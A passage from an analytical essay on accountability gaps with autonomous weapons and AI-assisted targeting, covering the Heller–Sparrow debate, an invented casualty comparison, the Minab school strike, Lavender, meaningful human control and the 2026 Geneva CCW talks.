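If existing gaps are unavoidable, governments can be excused for them, but not for buying a weapon that adds more, because they could decide not to buy it. Similarly, hospitals can't prevent every infection, but that doesn't excuse opening a ward without sinks. A defender of the weapon could reply that it would add no gaps because it would replace soldiers who make just as many blameless mistakes. That may be true, but showing it requires evidence of how often the weapon and the soldiers make such mistakes, not just the fact that some mistakes are unavoidable.

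### Whether the present gap is inevitable

Bo agrees with Heller that people already escape accountability for mistakes in war, and thinks this happens in more kinds of case than he mentions. But she denies that it has to continue. She gives several reasons for the present gap:

- Criminal law mainly covers harm that people intended.
- Governments lack the political will to deal with unintended harm to civilians.
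- Many people believe that harm to civilians, and a certain number of mistakes, are inevitable.
- So many people help to choose a target that each of them can believe someone else was at fault.

People could change most of this. Legislators can extend the law to recklessness, and voters can press governments to use it. Armies will keep dividing the work of targeting among specialists, but they can record what each one knew and make one officer check that their work fits together. The belief that mistakes are inevitable is partly true, but it also helps people excuse avoidable ones. Bo asks whether people overuse the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole system.

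Bo's argument is convincing for enforcement gaps. It doesn't apply to the bombardier whose bombs blew off course, since no fair law would punish him. Some of today's gaps are therefore inevitable, but those left by many of the American strikes in Iraq and Syria look avoidable. Heller's 2025 response defends his comparison between soldiers and machines against Bo's doubts, but doesn't address her claim that legal reform could narrow the existing gap.

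### Changing what counts as a crime

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove a forbidden act, a guilty state of mind and a causal link to the harm. Bo thinks AI makes each of these harder to apply. When she wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting, so she presents some of her changes as predictions about where the law is heading.

It may be unclear who launched an attack if software chose the target. Courts might have to consider the programmers, or the officials who reviewed the weapon's legality before its use. Bo also expects the law to focus more on failures to act, because people will increasingly supervise machines instead of firing weapons themselves. An operator who saw a drone turn towards a school bus and could have stopped it, but didn't, might then be guilty of a crime.

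She expects the required state of mind to change too. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the accused knew of the danger or took an unjustified risk, not that they wanted to hit civilians. That would cover the colonel who read that her drone confused buses with troop carriers and launched it anyway.

Causation is the hardest part, because years may pass between a programmer's decision and a death, and many other people may make decisions in between. Bo would have courts ask what the developers and users could foresee. She admits that a court may be unable to apply any test of causation if nobody can work out how the software reached its result. This is a serious limitation, because software that nobody can explain is a large part of what worries people about these weapons.

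In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt existing doctrines. They propose that courts recognise "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators", so that command responsibility and the rules on accomplices could cover crimes involving AI. They prefer this to strict liability. Their case study is the decision-support systems in Gaza.

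Their proposal would at least spare legislators from writing a new code. But Spadaro's objection applies to it directly, since a commander can't give software orders that it understands or punish it for disobeying. Bo's approach seems better because it focuses on what each person did wrong and doesn't require anyone to treat a program as a soldier.

None of Bo's changes would let courts convict a commander who had taken every reasonable care, nor should they. They would make it easier to convict careless people, whichever weapon they used. If courts learned to convict officers who recklessly relied on bad intelligence, they could also convict officers who recklessly relied on bad software. Bo's argument is therefore a problem both for defenders of autonomous weapons who treat today's enforcement gaps as unavoidable and for critics who assume the new gaps would be permanent.

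### Why ban only the new weapon

Critics who condemn both kinds of gap still have to explain why they want to ban autonomous weapons but not piloted bombers. Heller argues that if both would leave equally large gaps, accountability gives no reason for a ban, because the army would send soldiers instead and just as many people would be killed without anyone being accountable.

One answer is that different gaps need different remedies. An army can try a pilot who carelessly bombs a house, so banning all pilots would be an overreaction. But if Sparrow's machine unlawfully kills a farmer, there is nobody to try. Sparrow thinks that using such a machine is unfair either to the people it might kill or to the officer who would take the blame for something she couldn't control. An army can avoid this unfairness only by not using the machine. That is a good reason to treat it differently from a bomber,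 even if nobody is held accountable for the same number of deaths in each case.

Critics could also say that armies give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it. This practical point is sensible, but it applies to any dangerous weapon, and it may already be too late to act on it if the reports from Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia are accurate.

The answer about remedies doesn't work for a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank. If its commander was careless, she can stand trial like the pilot, and if she was careful, she is as blameless as the soldier in the mist. Someone who wants to ban such drones because nobody answers for their mistakes would have to show that the drones would cause more deaths for which nobody is to blame than soldiers do, or would make carelessness harder to prove.

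## Whether autonomous weapons would make the gap larger or smaller

The existing-practice reply also depends on its fourth premise, that deaths without an accountable person would not become more common with autonomous weapons. Heller's argument relies on this premise because he thinks errors that no court can punish count against the weapons only if soldiers make fewer such errors.

Heller expects autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50 per cent in Afghanistan. Software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry. Recognising a uniform or raised hands mostly means comparing what is visible with a description, and Heller thinks machines will eventually do this better than soldiers under fire. The people who program and activate a weapon also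 make their decisions before the battle, when they have time to think.

Heller also doubts that autonomous weapons would leave fewer people to convict. Suppose a weapon kills a group of policemen because it can't tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The officer who activated it may not have known about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it may have, and a court could then convict the programmer of aiding the crime. The more people are involved, the more likely it is that one of them knew. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has attacked the wrong people would also struggle to claim that they didn't expect it to happen again.

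The point about repeated errors holds only if somebody records the first error and tells the next operator. Pentagon reviewers dismissed some true reports of civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, so an army can't be relied on to do this.

Heller's standard rests on consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by their results. On this view, accountability matters mainly because punishing war criminals discourages later crimes. Heller objects to critics who would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons killed fewer civilians. He points out that Sparrow himself concedes that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong consequentialist case for the weapons, whatever else was wrong with them.

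### What "larger" means

Whether autonomous weapons would make the gap larger depends on what we count. In this invented example, human crews and autonomous weapons each carry out 1,000 attacks. Like Heller, we count deaths caused by blameless mistakes as wrongful.

| | Human crews | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deaths | 40 | 15 |
| Deaths for which someone could fairly answer | 30 | 3 |
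| Deaths for which someone does answer | 4 | 1 |
| Deaths for which nobody could fairly answer | 10 (25%) | 12 (80%) |
| Deaths for which nobody does answer | 36 (90%) | 14 (93%) |

A defender of the weapons has to rely on the number of deaths for which nobody is in fact held accountable, which falls from 36 to 14. This measure suits the existing-practice reply, because that reply is about what people already tolerate. It also reflects what the families experience.

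Sparrow's premise is that it must be possible to hold someone responsible, so the relevant figure for his argument is the number of deaths for which nobody could be held responsible. That number rises from 10 to 12 with autonomous weapons, even though they kill 25 fewer people.

Heller's own measure falls somewhere between these two. He counts deaths for which the law allows no conviction, including some caused by gross negligence. If most of the crews' avoidable mistakes were negligent, he would count many more than ten gaps for the crews, and the weapons would compare well. But if legislators made such negligence a crime, the crews' gap would shrink and the weapons would compare less well, even though the weapons themselves had not changed. So the result of Heller's comparison depends partly on reforms that Bo wants and Heller leaves out.

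Critics can also use the percentages. Sparrow rules out weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and 80 per cent is typical. A critic who speaks for the families could add that their chance of seeing anyone held accountable falls from 10 per cent to about 7.

But percentages are a poor measure of harm. Suppose better training prevented all 30 of the deaths for which the crews could be blamed, and the other 10 still happened. That would plainly be an improvement, yet the share of deaths for which nobody could answer would rise from 25 to 100 per cent. The percentages can also mislead about deterrence, which works only on people who might be at fault. In the example, someone answers for 4 of the 30 deaths for which a crew could be blamed, and for 1 of the 3 deaths for which someone behind an autonomous weapon could be blamed.

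### The argument over the comparison

The journal that published Heller's article ran two replies to it in 2025. In one, Bo argues that the machines can't be compared with soldiers because there are no statistics on soldiers' targeting errors. States also disagree about how many errors a weapon may make before it counts as indiscriminate, and Bo doubts that a weapon that is accurate in tests will be as accurate on a new battlefield.

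She also thinks it is wrong to treat people and machines as alternatives, because most armies intend to combine them. People choose the examples the software learns from, and the software then influences which targets other people consider. For example, a system might treat regular changes of phone number as one sign that someone is a fighter. If an officer approves a strike on an innocent man because the system flagged him this way, the mistake comes partly from whoever made the assumption, partly from the software that applied it to thousands of people, and partly from the officer.

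In the other reply, the political theorist Schwarz and the ethicist Renic challenge Heller's evidence about machines. He had cited a company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and another that detected weapons with nearly 95 per cent confidence. They point out that the second figure comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Developers often train and test military systems on small, artificial or unsuitable data sets, and software still has trouble recognising what people are doing, especially in poor-quality images.

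Schwarz and Renic also object that the laws of war assume a human being who understands what killing means, so a machine can't comply with them just by hitting the right targets. This is close to the dignity objection, and better data on whether humans or machines make more mistakes wouldn't answer it.

Heller answers that the burden of proof is always on the state that wants to use the weapon. The state must show that, in the kind of fighting it has in mind, the weapon would obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks states may show this fairly soon for combat in the air and at sea, but perhaps not for decades, if ever, for combat in crowded cities. He calls his argument empirical, and says he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if the weapons can't do better than soldiers.

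He replies to Bo that psychologists have studied how people make decisions under stress, and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. He replies to Schwarz and Renic that soldiers have poor training data too. An army can put software through far more practice battles than any soldier could fight, and can't safely give a recruit a realistic fear of death. Where people and software work together, he wants people involved only when the software is unreliable.

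Heller is right that the machine's flaws prove little unless we also consider the soldier's. But his studies of stress and marksmanship don't show how many civilians soldiers wrongly kill per attack, and a state would need that figure to meet his burden of proof. If Bo is right that the human figures are missing, then Heller's standard forbids most uses of autonomous weapons for now, at least near civilians, even though his argument first appears to favor their manufacturers.

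Who checks the proof also matters. An army that undercounted civilian deaths, as the Pentagon did in Iraq and Syria, would make its soldiers look more careful than they are and set too high a standard for the machines. If it also undercounted civilian deaths caused by the machines, it could make almost any weapon look safe.

### Some reported error rates

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Pentagon data comparing human analysts with Maven, a targeting system that the American company Palantir built. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, while the analysts identified 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's score fell below 30 per cent. An experimental targeting program that the US Air Force described in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence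 rating was 90 per cent.

These figures favour the humans, but they are old. Bloomberg published the Maven data in 2024, and such software has developed quickly since. The figures also measure how well software and analysts identify objects, not how often soldiers and weapons attack the wrong people.

A single accuracy score also doesn't show how dangerous a system is to civilians. Bo distinguishes between recognising a target and recognising that something isn't one. A drone that finds every enemy tank but also attacks one tractor in ten endangers farmers, yet it could have a better overall score than a drone that misses half the tanks but harms no civilians.

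An estimate from Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, has the same problem, because it doesn't measure wrongful deaths. He told Livingstone that automatic targeting misses more than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Matviyuk does worry about wrongful deaths, and says his company leaves the final command to strike to a human operator to protect civilians.

### A mistake that people and software made together

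On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the account below relies on officials who described the investigation anonymously.

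The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that an intelligence analyst noticed a change at the site in 2019 and recorded it with a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The military reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says some staff relied on Maven to notice outdated intelligence. The same officials said that nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had looked at the site.

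The Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab was not an autonomous weapon, because it flies to a location that people have given it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show that software decided by itself to attack a school. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the strike a human error, because people had failed to keep the data up to date. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

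If we had to class Minab as either a human or a machine error, we would probably call it human, but that would leave out part of what went wrong. People had less reason to check the address themselves if they expected the software to do it, and less time if the software had helped to shorten the work from hours to minutes. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) objects for a similar reason to asking only whether an AI system mistook the school for a target. Minab therefore supports Bo's claim that human and machine errors are hard to separate.

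Somebody decided how quickly the staff had to finish the target list, and somebody approved the target in Minab, so the strike doesn't support the claim that such errors leave nobody responsible. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the project from which Maven grew, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Yet the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Unless that changes, the strike will leave a very large gap in enforcement.

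Software may also help to prevent similar mistakes. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven for finding inconsistencies in old intelligence, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. A tool that reliably detected playgrounds in satellite pictures could save many lives, regardless of who was accountable for the deaths it failed to prevent.

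### More attacks

An army with more accurate weapons may still kill more people if it attacks more often. In the invented example, the crews and the weapons each carried out 1,000 attacks. If the weapons were so quick and cheap that the army launched 3,000 attacks instead, they would cause 45 wrongful deaths, compared with the crews' 40. Nobody could be held accountable for 36 of the 45, and in practice nobody would be held accountable for 42. The weapons would match the crews' total of wrongful deaths once the army used them about 2.7 times as often as it used crews.

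Decision-support software has already increased the pace of targeting, as it did on the first day of the campaign against Iran. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that users of a system like Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warns that AI can increase the number of accidents as well as targets, by magnifying old sources of error and adding new ones.

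None of this proves that total deaths have risen. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites a human rights group's count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the Iran war, but that total doesn't separate strikes planned with AI from others. A faster campaign might also be shorter. Still, Khan linked many of the deaths in Iraq and Syria to the speed of the bombing, and that bombing was far less automated.

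Autonomous weapons may also make governments more willing to go to war, because voters in democracies dislike wars in which many of their own soldiers die, and machines could be sent instead. Heller considers this the most persuasive argument against the weapons, and he strengthens it. Experiments suggest that voters also dislike wars that kill many foreign civilians, so he reasons that if the weapons do kill fewer civilians, voters will have less reason to object to a war.

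Heller concludes that better weapons may well make war more common, but he doesn't think this justifies a ban, because a ban would endanger soldiers defending their own country as well as those invading someone else's, and the same argument would count against high-altitude bombers, piloted drones and even sniper rifles. That is a fair reply to someone who objects only to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't support the premise that deaths that no one answers for would not become more common. If there are more wars, the total number of these deaths could rise even if the rate of error in each war falls.

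This is also a problem for his standard. He asks states to compare a weapon with soldiers in a particular kind of combat. A weapon could pass every such comparison and still increase wrongful deaths by making that kind of combat more frequent, and a consequentialist ought to count those deaths too.

### The accountability surface

Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, proposes comparing weapons by their effect on an army's "accountability surface", the degree to which the people involved in using force can be held accountable for undue harm. He adapts the term from computer security, where a system's "attack surface" is the extent to which hackers can get at it. For every new tool, from a drone to a program that summarises intelligence, we should ask whether it would make the accountability surface larger or smaller.

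He expects automation to shrink it. A program might wrongly detect a weapons store in a building, leading planners to overestimate the building's importance and send aircraft to bomb it. If none of them could have noticed the error, it would be unreasonable to blame them. It would also be unfair to blame the program's engineers for a fault that nobody knew about.

Holland Michel also argues that fewer deaths would not resolve the worry about accountability, since an army that rarely harms civilians can still hold no one accountable when it does. This is correct, and it explains why the two sides so often argue about different things. In the invented example, the defender correctly points to 25 lives saved, while the critic correctly points to a smaller chance that anyone will answer for a death.

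The proposal is useful because it doesn't depend on whether a weapon counts as autonomous, so it would have applied to the software behind Minab. He recommends that armies list the ways a tool and its user might fail, and decide beforehand who would answer for each. However, he doesn't say how to measure the surface. He also uses the term sometimes for whether people could be held accountable and sometimes for whether they are in practice, and these can change in opposite directions.

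Holland Michel avoids one weakness of Heller's standard, which takes soldiers' present record as the benchmark. He calls existing systems of accountability deeply imperfect and wants to raise the standard for everyone who uses force. Under Heller's test, a new weapon would pass even if it caused as many deaths for which no one was held accountable as the air war against ISIS did, and it would be strange to be satisfied with that.

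### Whether fewer deaths could make up for having nobody to ask

Suppose a weapon caused one wrongful death for every 40 that crews caused, but nobody could be asked to explain what it did or the decision to launch it. For a consequentialist, saving those 39 lives seems to be reason enough to prefer the weapon. Some critics come close to this view. Heller quotes three philosophers who think autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons, but who allow that a fall in civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might matter more.

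Others think that commanders have a duty to answer for what they do, whatever the results. People do accept some duties of this kind. An army may not torture a prisoner's daughter to find out where his unit is hiding, even to save lives, because it would wrong the girl. But the duty to answer for a killing is owed mainly to the people who might be killed and to their families. If an army were about to attack their town, and they didn't know which of them would die, almost all of them would presumably prefer the weapon that kills one to the crews that kill 40, so it would be odd to insist on the crews for their sake.

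A better reason to refuse is that a weapon's error rate can change when engineers update the software, officers loosen the description of the target, or the army moves from a desert to a city. If nobody had to explain the deaths, the army could let the rate rise from one to 20 or 50, and the townspeople would have no way to find out. They could rely on the lower number only if somebody had to keep the records, publish them and justify each decision to go on using the weapon. If nobody were answerable at all, the townspeople would therefore lose most of their reason to believe that the weapon saves lives.

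Simple autonomous weapons don't require such a complete loss of accountability. After a drone makes a mistake, its commander can still explain the launch, and the ministry can say how often the drone has made the same mistake. If both remained possible, saving 25 lives in every 1,000 attacks would seem to matter more than two extra deaths for which nobody could answer, as long as the army didn't then carry out 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000.

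## What a rule requiring a responsible human would have to demand

The simplest rule that would satisfy the objection would require a person to approve every target before a weapon attacks it. Armies could still use software to find targets, and relatives of anyone killed would always have somebody to ask about the death. But a person can approve a target so quickly that they have hardly decided anything.

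Two imaginary attacks help test such rules. In one, an army wants to kill a rocket engineer whose name and photograph it has. In the other, it wants to kill any armed man who crosses a certain dry riverbed towards its lines.

### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants.

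One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". The sources said that the main check was that the target was a man, and that the army relied on Lavender's lists although it knew that about one name in ten was wrong.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If one in ten names was wrong, he would have approved about 3,700 people by mistake.

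The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. The magazine did not publish the system's records, so readers couldn't check the error rate, how common the 20-second approvals were, or how many people died because of them. But in both accounts a human approves each target, which makes Lavender a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

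Lavender also makes it harder to distinguish killing a named person from killing whoever fits a description. The officer approved an attack on a particular man, but if the sources are right, he was on Lavender's list because he matched a pattern in the data.

### A name without responsibility

If a man on the list was a baker with no link to Hamas, his brother could in principle use the signature to find out which officer approved the attack. He could then ask why that officer thought the baker was a fighter. The officer wouldn't know. He could only say that the software had given the baker a high score and that he had confirmed the baker was male.

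The officer bears some blame, since he knew he was approving deaths without checking the evidence and could have refused. But he is to blame mainly for taking part in a bad procedure. The people who decided that 20 seconds was enough, and that one mistake in ten was acceptable, seem more to blame, and their names may not appear on the approval. A rule that required only a signature could protect them, because an inquiry might stop at the junior officer.

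Human approval can work better in the riverbed case than in the engineer's. An operator with a clear video picture can see whether a man is carrying a rifle and whether he has put his hands up, which are most of the facts that matter. A picture of the engineer's house shows very little of what the person approving the attack needs to know. The evidence that he builds rockets is in intelligence files, which nobody can read properly in 20 seconds. So an attack on a named person may involve less human judgement, even if it looks more like a human decision.

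### The pace of battle

Sparrow expected armies to have strong reasons to remove the human. An enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and a person takes longer to decide than a machine. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that lets its machines fire without it. A requirement for human approval could therefore be the first rule armies abandon in a serious war.

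This is a good argument about some kinds of fighting. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the drones reported in Ukraine flew without any link to an operator. But the argument doesn't explain the 20 seconds in the Lavender account. Abraham's sources said the army often attacked suspected militants while they were at home at night with their families. Such targets didn't require a decision in 20 seconds. The army hurried because of how many people it wanted to attack, and its commanders could have chosen to attack fewer.

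A rule could allow a ship's guns to fire at missiles automatically, since missiles have nobody on board, but require hours of checking before an attack on a house.

### What control consists of

Campaigners and diplomats have argued for more than a decade about "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" is supposed to rule out the officer with 20 seconds. To do that, a rule would have to require several things of the person in control:

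- **Knowledge of the weapon.** She knows what it mistakes for a target, and how often.
- **Knowledge of the situation.** She knows who is likely to be in the area, and why the target is lawful.
- **Time.** She has long enough to use what she knows.
- **Power to stop.** She can refuse or call off the attack, and nobody will punish her for doing so on good grounds.
- **A record.** Somebody can later find out what she knew and what she decided.

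How much time she needs depends on what she has to check. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that a target in an empty desert is a radar, but it isn't enough to confirm the engineer's occupation.

Without the record, an inquiry can't tell whether the commander was careful, as with the soldier whose file the army lost. Unlike the other items on the list, the record doesn't give her more control over the attack.

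Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the Geneva talks in March, claims that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This can't be right as stated, since a commander who knowingly releases a weapon that nobody can control is to blame for doing so. The claim is more plausible for a commander who had good reason to think she was in control but wasn't. If the campaign's rule kept armies from putting anyone in that position, there would be fewer deaths for which no one could fairly be held accountable.

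### Deciding before the launch

If there is no time to decide during an attack, people could decide beforehand. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts that met in Geneva (GGE on LAWS), lists ways to do this. Armies would limit the types of target, the area, the length of the mission and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission while in use, for example by learning, unless a human intervened. People would also have to be able to switch it off in time, or it would have to deactivate or destroy itself.

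Limiting how long a weapon stays active would make a large difference at the riverbed. If civilians cross it once every ten days on average, a weapon active for six hours has about a 1 in 40 chance of meeting them. A weapon active for a month would meet them three times on average. An officer who chose a month would find it hard to call the resulting deaths unforeseeable.

These limits help less in the engineer's case. The force targeting him could restrict the drone to one street, one hour and one attack, which would stop it from killing dozens of people by mistake. But it could still kill his cousin, who looks like him and is borrowing his car.

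*Meaningful human command* proposes that commanders write "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients set out what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would decide beforehand, without hurry, what a weapon may do in circumstances she expects to arise too quickly or too slowly for a person to supervise. For the riverbed, she might allow attacks on armed men between two bends until dusk, but forbid them if anyone in the group is unarmed or tries to surrender.

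A directive is much better than Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, because the commander who wrote it can be asked to defend what it says. If she left out surrender, she is responsible for the omission. A directive also partly answers Sparrow's point about pace, since she does her thinking before the battle.

But the comparison with medicine is weak in two ways. A patient's directive is about her own body, while the people in the riverbed haven't consented to anything. Doctors also use their judgement when a patient's directive doesn't fit what has happened, but here the weapon's software has to apply the directive. A clause that forbids attacks on surrendering men protects nobody if the software can't recognise surrender. The commander would have to know whether it can, so a directive can't replace knowledge of the weapon.

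Circumstances can also change after she signs. The engineer might defect, or the informant who named him might admit to lying. So a directive against a named person should expire quickly, and somebody should have to confirm the intelligence again just before launch. A directive for the riverbed needs fresh information about the place, such as whether refugees have started using the crossing.

### Telling the legislature

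A rule could also make someone answerable by requiring the government to notify its legislature when it approves or uses an autonomous weapon. The United States already has a limited form of this. Under laws passed in 2023 and 2024, the Pentagon must tell congressional committees within 30 days of changing its policy on autonomous weapons, and must report each year until 2029 on the lethal ones it has approved and deployed.

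Notifying legislators entitles them to ask questions, and ministers usually care what legislators think of them. Notification would work best for attacks by description. Legislators could ask why the army had defined its targets so broadly, how long its weapons stayed active, and how many civilians they had killed. They wouldn't need to know anything about the individual men in the riverbed to see that a month is too long for a weapon to stay active.

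An attack on the engineer is harder for them to judge. The government would probably keep the intelligence secret, and a notice that it had killed one dangerous man wouldn't show whether he was dangerous. A few legislators might see the evidence in private, but they couldn't tell his family what they had learned.

Notifying a legislature also doesn't change who is to blame for an attack. A legislature that received a notice and did nothing might share some responsibility for the policy, but it wouldn't have decided on any particular attack. A notice that arrives after the attack can only help prevent later mistakes.

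### What governments and the Red Cross want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would forbid the army from using autonomous weapons in either imaginary attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes barring states from developing or using autonomous weapons that people set off by their presence, or whose target profile represents "one or more persons". Because that wording includes a single person, it covers a drone that searches for the engineer's face as well as one that searches for armed men.

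The ICRC's main reason is that it finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces would use the weapons, and that criminals and terrorists would get hold of them. These reasons would still apply if every commander wrote a perfect directive and accepted all the blame for the deaths.

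It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. To show the danger of attacking other objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a journey and then return. A weapon sent to attack the bus might arrive after the soldiers had left. This limit is sensible, but it would not have saved the children killed by the colonel's drone, because the troop carriers she sent it to destroy are military by nature.

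António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. In August 2026 he and the ICRC's president jointly urged states to use the November conference to start negotiating one.

The British government has argued that existing law is enough. It told a House of Lords committee in 2024 that international humanitarian law, which restricts how wars are fought, already provides a robust framework for regulating weapons. Since 2022, British policy has opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The government is right that the law already imposes duties on anyone who launches a drone. But its argument is less convincing as an answer to the objection, because prosecutors rarely enforce those duties when human pilots break them, and no criminal law would make a careful commander guilty.

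The American rule is looser than many people assume, because it doesn't require anybody to approve each target. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the people who use them must take appropriate care and follow the law. Most of the control therefore comes before the launch. Whether the directive would allow the riverbed attack depends on what those officials think is appropriate.

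At the end of the Geneva experts' talks in September 2026, Turkey said for the record that references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant control of a weapon. According to an unofficial transcript from the United Nations, its delegate also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. On this reading, a government could accept a text that requires human control without changing anything its army does.

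### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US defence department, one of its customers, use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic wouldn't give way, the government declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

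In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI systems weren't reliable enough and proper safeguards didn't exist. His objection would become weaker as the models improved, but Sparrow's would not, because he thinks the problem gets worse as machines become better at deciding for themselves.

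The department said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, so the two sides disagreed partly about who should set the rule. The department had a reasonable case that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. But its directive lets its own officials decide what "appropriate" means, and a supplier who doubts their judgement has few ways to object other than refusing to sell.

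OpenAI, a rival company, reached an agreement with the department soon afterwards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement included the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. That principle is weaker than a promise that a human will approve each target. The commander at the riverbed could satisfy it by taking responsibility for a weapon that chose every victim itself. The officer with 20 seconds might also satisfy it, unless somebody spelled out what he had to know.

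### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members opened a review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that the members start negotiating binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons.

Nations in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed on 21 November to spend two more years working on a possible accord, but did not commit to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The group of experts can recommend whether the result should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged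 that it might also be seen as falling short.

A stronger result was unlikely because the convention's 128 members work by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, says that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. In a UN General Assembly committee, which doesn't need consensus, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in October. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control.

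The two further years of work can build on a report that the experts adopted on 4 September. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this could cover a changing network of sensors and software as well as a single drone. A program like Lavender might count as part of an autonomous weapon if an army connected it to drones that could fire without approval. If an officer has to approve each attack, the system is probably outside the definition, even if he spends only 20 seconds on each.

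The definition may also treat the engineer differently from the armed men in the riverbed. The chair of the talks explained that the definition covers cases where the weapon itself chooses targets from a category. He contrasted this with a specific group that the people planning the attack have picked, such as a particular military formation. The armed men are clearly a category, but people picked the engineer, so a drone sent to find him might fall outside the definition. Its software would still have to decide whether a given face was his, and the family would ask about that decision if the drone killed his cousin instead.

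On accountability, the experts' draft of December 2025 begins from the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons. The draft would require states to ensure that individuals are accountable, keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and have effective internal ways to investigate possible violations of the laws of war.

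The words "for their decisions" do not resolve the hardest case. If a careful commander launches a well-tested drone and it murders a farmer, the draft makes the commander responsible for the launch and rules out blaming the drone, but it identifies nobody to blame for the murder.

The draft would do more for cases of carelessness, if the investigations were honest. But they would be internal, as they were in Iraq and Syria, where the Pentagon's reviewers worked for the army whose strikes they reviewed. The draft does not entitle a victim's family to an answer.

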